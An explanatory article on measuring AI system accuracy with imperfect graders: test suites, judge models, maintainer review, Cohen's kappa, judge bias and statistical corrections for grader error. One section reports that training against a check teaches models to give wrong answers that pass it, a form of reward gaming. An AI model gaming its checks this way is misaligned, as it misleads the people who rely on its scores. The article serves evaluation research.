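The gap was also visible only because the larger test suite was not used to choose the programs. If the same limited tests had been used for both choosing and grading, every accepted program would have counted as correct. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of a system's accuracy when the system used the benchmark's own tests to select its answers.

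### Training against a check

Training has the same effect as redrawing, but more gradually. It shifts the model toward answers that pass the check, whether or not they are right. The mistakes the check catches become rarer, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones it misses.

To keep the numbers simple, suppose a check never rejects a right answer. Training makes failing answers four times rarer, and the other two kinds grow in proportion:

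| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 812 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 80 | 108 |
| Wrong answers that fail | 320 | 80 |
| Score according to the check | 68% | 92% |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 57% |

The model has improved from 60% right to 81%, but the unchanged check now accepts more than half of the model's mistakes. Correcting the new score with the old 20% rate would give an estimate of 90% right.

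This is a mild case, because right answers and false passes grew at the same rate. If passing the check with a wrong answer is easier to learn than solving the problem, false passes can grow faster and displace right answers, as in the arithmetic experiment that rewarded the word "python". Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) argue in *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* that earlier analyses understated the risk because they treated a check's errors as random. Real checks tend to make the same error on the same type of answer, and a model can learn that pattern.

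Some developers keep the answers that pass and train the model on them as examples, instead of using the verdict as a reward. Stroebl and colleagues warn that false passes then enter the training data labelled as correct. For the hard question above, about 91% of the kept examples would be wrong.

Training against two checks at once rewards wrong answers that pass both, so checks that rarely passed the same wrong answers at first can end up doing so often. It is safer to keep one check out of training and use it only to measure progress. If the pass rate on the training check keeps rising while the rate on the other stalls, the model is probably learning to give wrong answers that pass the training check. This works only if the two checks have different weaknesses, since wrong answers that pass both would raise both rates.

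## When graders disagree

Suppose the test script passes the library's program and a judge model fails it. There are three possible reasons:

- One grader is mistaken. The judge may have overlooked the grace period.
- A grader is noisy. The judge fails the program now but would pass it if asked again.
- The graders measure different things. The tests check the fines, and the judge has instructions to reject code that is hard to maintain.

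The effect of averaging verdicts or taking a majority vote depends on why the graders disagree. If only one of five graders is mistaken, the vote corrects the mistake. If a judge is noisy, a vote over repeated runs gives its most common verdict, which may be wrong. The same is true of votes among a model's own answers. If the graders measure different things, the average has no clear meaning. For example, if 90% of programs charge the right fines and 40% are easy to maintain, the average of 65% isn't the share of programs with any particular quality.

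### Tests and maintainers

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 that involves all three causes. METR had four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. Nobody told the maintainers which patches came from an AI.

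Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for noise, though these averages put the share nearer 40%.

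The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points, which is still large.

The maintainers' strictness about details explains some of the gap. They rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the patches they rejected were close to passing. METR also tried a looser rule, counting a patch as passing if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches passed under this rule. The unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so most of it remained.

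Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reason determines whether the tests made a mistake:

| Main reason | What was wrong | False pass of the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs | Yes |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something unrelated | Yes |
| Code quality | The code is wordy or ignores the project's standards | No, because the tests don't measure this |

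A few rejections had no recorded category. The tests are supposed to catch the first two problems, and SWE-bench includes its pass-to-pass tests specifically for the second. A patch that works but ignores the project's style should pass if the question is whether the bug is fixed, but not if the question is whether the patch is ready to merge. This is probably one reason maintainers rejected far more passing patches than most of the added test suites did, which was 8% to 20%.

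Maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and that good style is partly a matter of opinion.

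Each model in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one way of running the models. The maintainers couldn't use their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

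METR also found that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

The main analysis treats every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. This supports the assumption, but METR didn't choose the patches at random, and one issue in 27 is compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to about 19%.

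### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

No two maintainers in METR's study reviewed the same patch, so it can't show how often they disagree with each other. When two graders do judge the same answers, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which their verdicts match. It can be very misleading when nearly all answers pass. Suppose two graders each pass 950 of 1,000 answers:

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails |
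|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 900 | 50 |
| Grader 1 fails | 50 | 0 |

If two graders each fail 5% of the answers but never fail the same one, they agree on 90% of the answers. If each instead failed 5% independently at random, both would pass an answer 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5%. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use these percentages in *Rating Roulette* to argue against relying on raw agreement.

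Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each grader had passed half of the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

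Kappa changes with the share of right answers, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. Check A from the 1,000-answer example has a 20% false-pass rate and a 5% false-fail rate. When 60% of the answers are right, its verdicts are correct 89% of the time and kappa is 0.77. When 98% are right, its verdicts are correct 94.7% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.36. Match rates can also mislead. In FACTS Grounding, a program that passed every answer would have matched people more often than either of the newer judges did. So it is better to report a check's two error rates when a reference standard is available, and to use kappa for comparing graders when neither is the standard.

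*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models with human labels. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. That can't be the whole explanation, because with three equally common labels (first, second or tie), 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 84.9% excludes cases that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers probably describe different sets of answers.

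### Judges that contradict themselves

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to judge which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict, and for one pair 56% did. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so judges may be more consistent on ordinary cases. Some of the inconsistency may also come from a preference for the first or second answer, because the order of the answers varied between runs.

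Setting the temperature to zero reduced these reversals to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. At the normal temperature, a majority verdict needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But the 50-run verdict is only that judge's most frequent verdict, so more runs can't correct for a poor choice of judge or prompt. The two judges' 50-run verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs, a kappa of 0.51, and rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

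Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each. Even the steadiest, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. They also tested the judges on summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run, while turning off the randomness to make verdicts repeatable lowered it slightly.

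A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, one of the highest, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time when the two positions should have won equally often. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two small models scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's scores were closer to people's.

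A majority vote over repeated verdicts finds the right label only if the judge is right more than half the time on correct answers and also on wrong ones (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). The smallest model in that study accepted 78.6% of wrong answers, so asking it again would usually produce the same mistake.

### Judges that favour their own family

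A judge may rank its own model's answer highly because it is biased or because the answer is good. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these two explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from four companies answered 620 medical questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers with their sources hidden. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

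Naming the model behind each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so the judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as style, rather than to the label. These figures compare judges with one another. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which rankings were closer to theirs.

A judge's apparent bias can also depend on whether it scores answers or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. The scores alone would have suggested that Terra graded its own answers harshly.

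Judges also favour other models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models in 9,312 comparisons, and no judge graded its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges. With the answers held fixed in this way, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others instead gives 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers than Yi.

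Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect. Answer order was an even bigger problem, since swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons.

Family bias isn't universal. *Play Favorites* (2025) found none in the Llama and Mistral families, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The evidence is mixed on whether a rubric (a list of specific criteria) removes the bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families graded against a rubric and showed no sign of bias, as both gave Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher marks than GPT-5.6 Luna's. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges still favoured their own answers on programming tasks with objective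 criteria, and Ansari and colleagues measured about the same bias with and without a rubric. A rubric is probably still worth using, because the bias was much worse when judges chose between two answers than when they applied a rubric.

### Panels, appeals and human review

A vote among judges from different model families reduces the influence of each judge's preferences. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation*, a majority vote of five judges from five families reduced self-preference bias on a test of instruction-following. However, Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that had equal numbers from each family. A vote also can't remove errors that most of the judges share.

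Another option is to appeal to a stronger grader whenever the first two disagree, but it isn't always obvious which grader is stronger. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), which has a second model audit the first one's verdict, found that an auditor from the same family was not enough and that the best choice depended on the type of bias. Kimi-K2.5 was the hardest to sway with appeals to authority, and GLM-5 with statements of what the user wanted to hear. So an evaluator should choose the third grader by testing candidates on the kind of question in dispute.

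Sending disputed answers to a person uses expensive time where the graders are known to have made at least one mistake, assuming they measure the same thing. Take the 1,000 answers again, with checks A and B, and suppose the reviewer is always right:

| | Errors independent | B accepts every wrong answer that A accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers to review | 236 | 124 |
| Wrong answers that both pass | 24 | 80 |
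| Precision of a pass after review | 96.1% | 88.2% |

Shared errors nearly halve the reviewer's work and more than triple the number of wrong answers that get through. Fewer disputes are therefore not evidence that the graders are improving. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure of disagreement gives a unanimous panel the same score whether it is right or wrong. The reviewer should also see a random sample of the undisputed answers.

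Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they can disagree about what counts as a fault, as the engineers and the agent-assisted reviewers sometimes did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. But a person can notice when two graders are applying different standards. The evaluator then doesn't have to choose between them and can report two results, such as "fixes the bug" and "ready to merge".

### Estimating error rates without known answers

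In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each grader's error rates from the verdicts alone. For pass-or-fail verdicts from several graders, it works like this:

1. Assume at first that the majority verdict on each answer is right.
2. Estimate the share of right answers and each grader's false-pass and false-fail rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each answer is right.
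4. Estimate the rates again, weighting each answer by its probability, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, as in the first section, and a fail multiplies them by $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. If 60% of answers are right, the starting odds are 1.5. When A passes an answer and B fails it, the odds become 1.5 × (0.95/0.20) × (0.10/0.70), or about 1.02, so the answer has about a 50% chance of being right. When A fails it and B passes it, the chance is only 22%, although a simple vote would produce a tie in both cases.

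The method usually needs at least three graders. Two pass-or-fail graders produce four combinations of verdicts, and so three independent frequencies, but the method has to estimate five unknowns: the share of right answers and two error rates for each grader. With three graders, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two judge models, but used 400 human labels to set its starting values.

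Dawid and Skene also assume that the graders' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If three judges all pass any answer that sounds confident, the method will treat their agreement as proof of accuracy and may underrate a fourth judge that is right. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without any limit on how the errors depend on each other, the verdicts are compatible with any share of right answers from 0% to 100%, because the judges could be producing the same pattern of verdicts on right answers as on wrong ones.

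The method also goes wrong when graders measure different things. With two test suites and one maintainer, it would probably treat what the suites have in common as the truth and estimate a high error rate for the maintainer. The method also sorts answers into fixed classes, which is a problem when quality varies by degree. *AGORA* (2026) shows that this mismatch leaves an error that more data doesn't remove.

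### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If labelled answers are available, an evaluator can measure a check's error rates directly and correct its score. The score $p$ consists of right answers that pass and wrong answers that pass:

$$p = r(1-\beta) + (1-r)\alpha = \alpha + r(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Solving for the share of right answers gives

$$r = \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Check A passes 650 of the 1,000 answers, so

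$$r = \frac{0.65-0.20}{1-0.05-0.20} = \frac{0.45}{0.75} = 0.60$$

This recovers the true 60%, although it doesn't show which of the passed answers are wrong. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) take the formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests and add a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. If people had labelled 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure A's rates, the margin would be plus or minus about 7 points. Grading a million more answers with A would reduce it only to about 5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

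Chen and colleagues show how to bound the share of right answers when an evaluator knows only limits on the error rates. For example, if A passes at least 95% of right answers and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones, a score of 65% means that between 56% and 68% of the answers are right. This range doesn't require any assumption about independence.

METR divides by 68%, which is the same formula with a false-fail rate of 32% and a false-pass rate of zero. METR therefore assumes that maintainers never accept an unsuitable patch and that they reject suitable AI patches as often as suitable human ones. If maintainers also accepted 10% of unsuitable patches, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 41% instead of 50%.

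The formula can give a negative corrected share, for example when a check has a false-pass rate of 3.2% but passes only 2% of answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction for a judge with that false-pass rate and replaces any negative result with zero. More importantly, the study assumes that error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs of review comments also hold for the 65,704 pairs the judge then classified.

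Lee and colleagues show that the labelled sample can have a different share of right answers from the test, as long as the error rates are the same in both. That condition often fails when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, but the second makes subtler mistakes, so A accepts 20% of the first model's wrong answers and 30% of the second's. Their scores are 65% and 69%. Correcting both with the 20% rate gives 60% and 65.3%, which increases a false difference of 4 points to more than 5.

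Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its $J$, the $1-\alpha-\beta$ in the formula, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

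| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model far ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value. Using separate error rates removed most of that bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the formula divides by $J$, which was close to zero. PPI++ starts from people's labels on a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to refine the result, so it relies less on a bad judge. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

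In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the judge's $J$ values were higher, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each model before comparing corrected scores, which requires a labelled sample of each model's answers.
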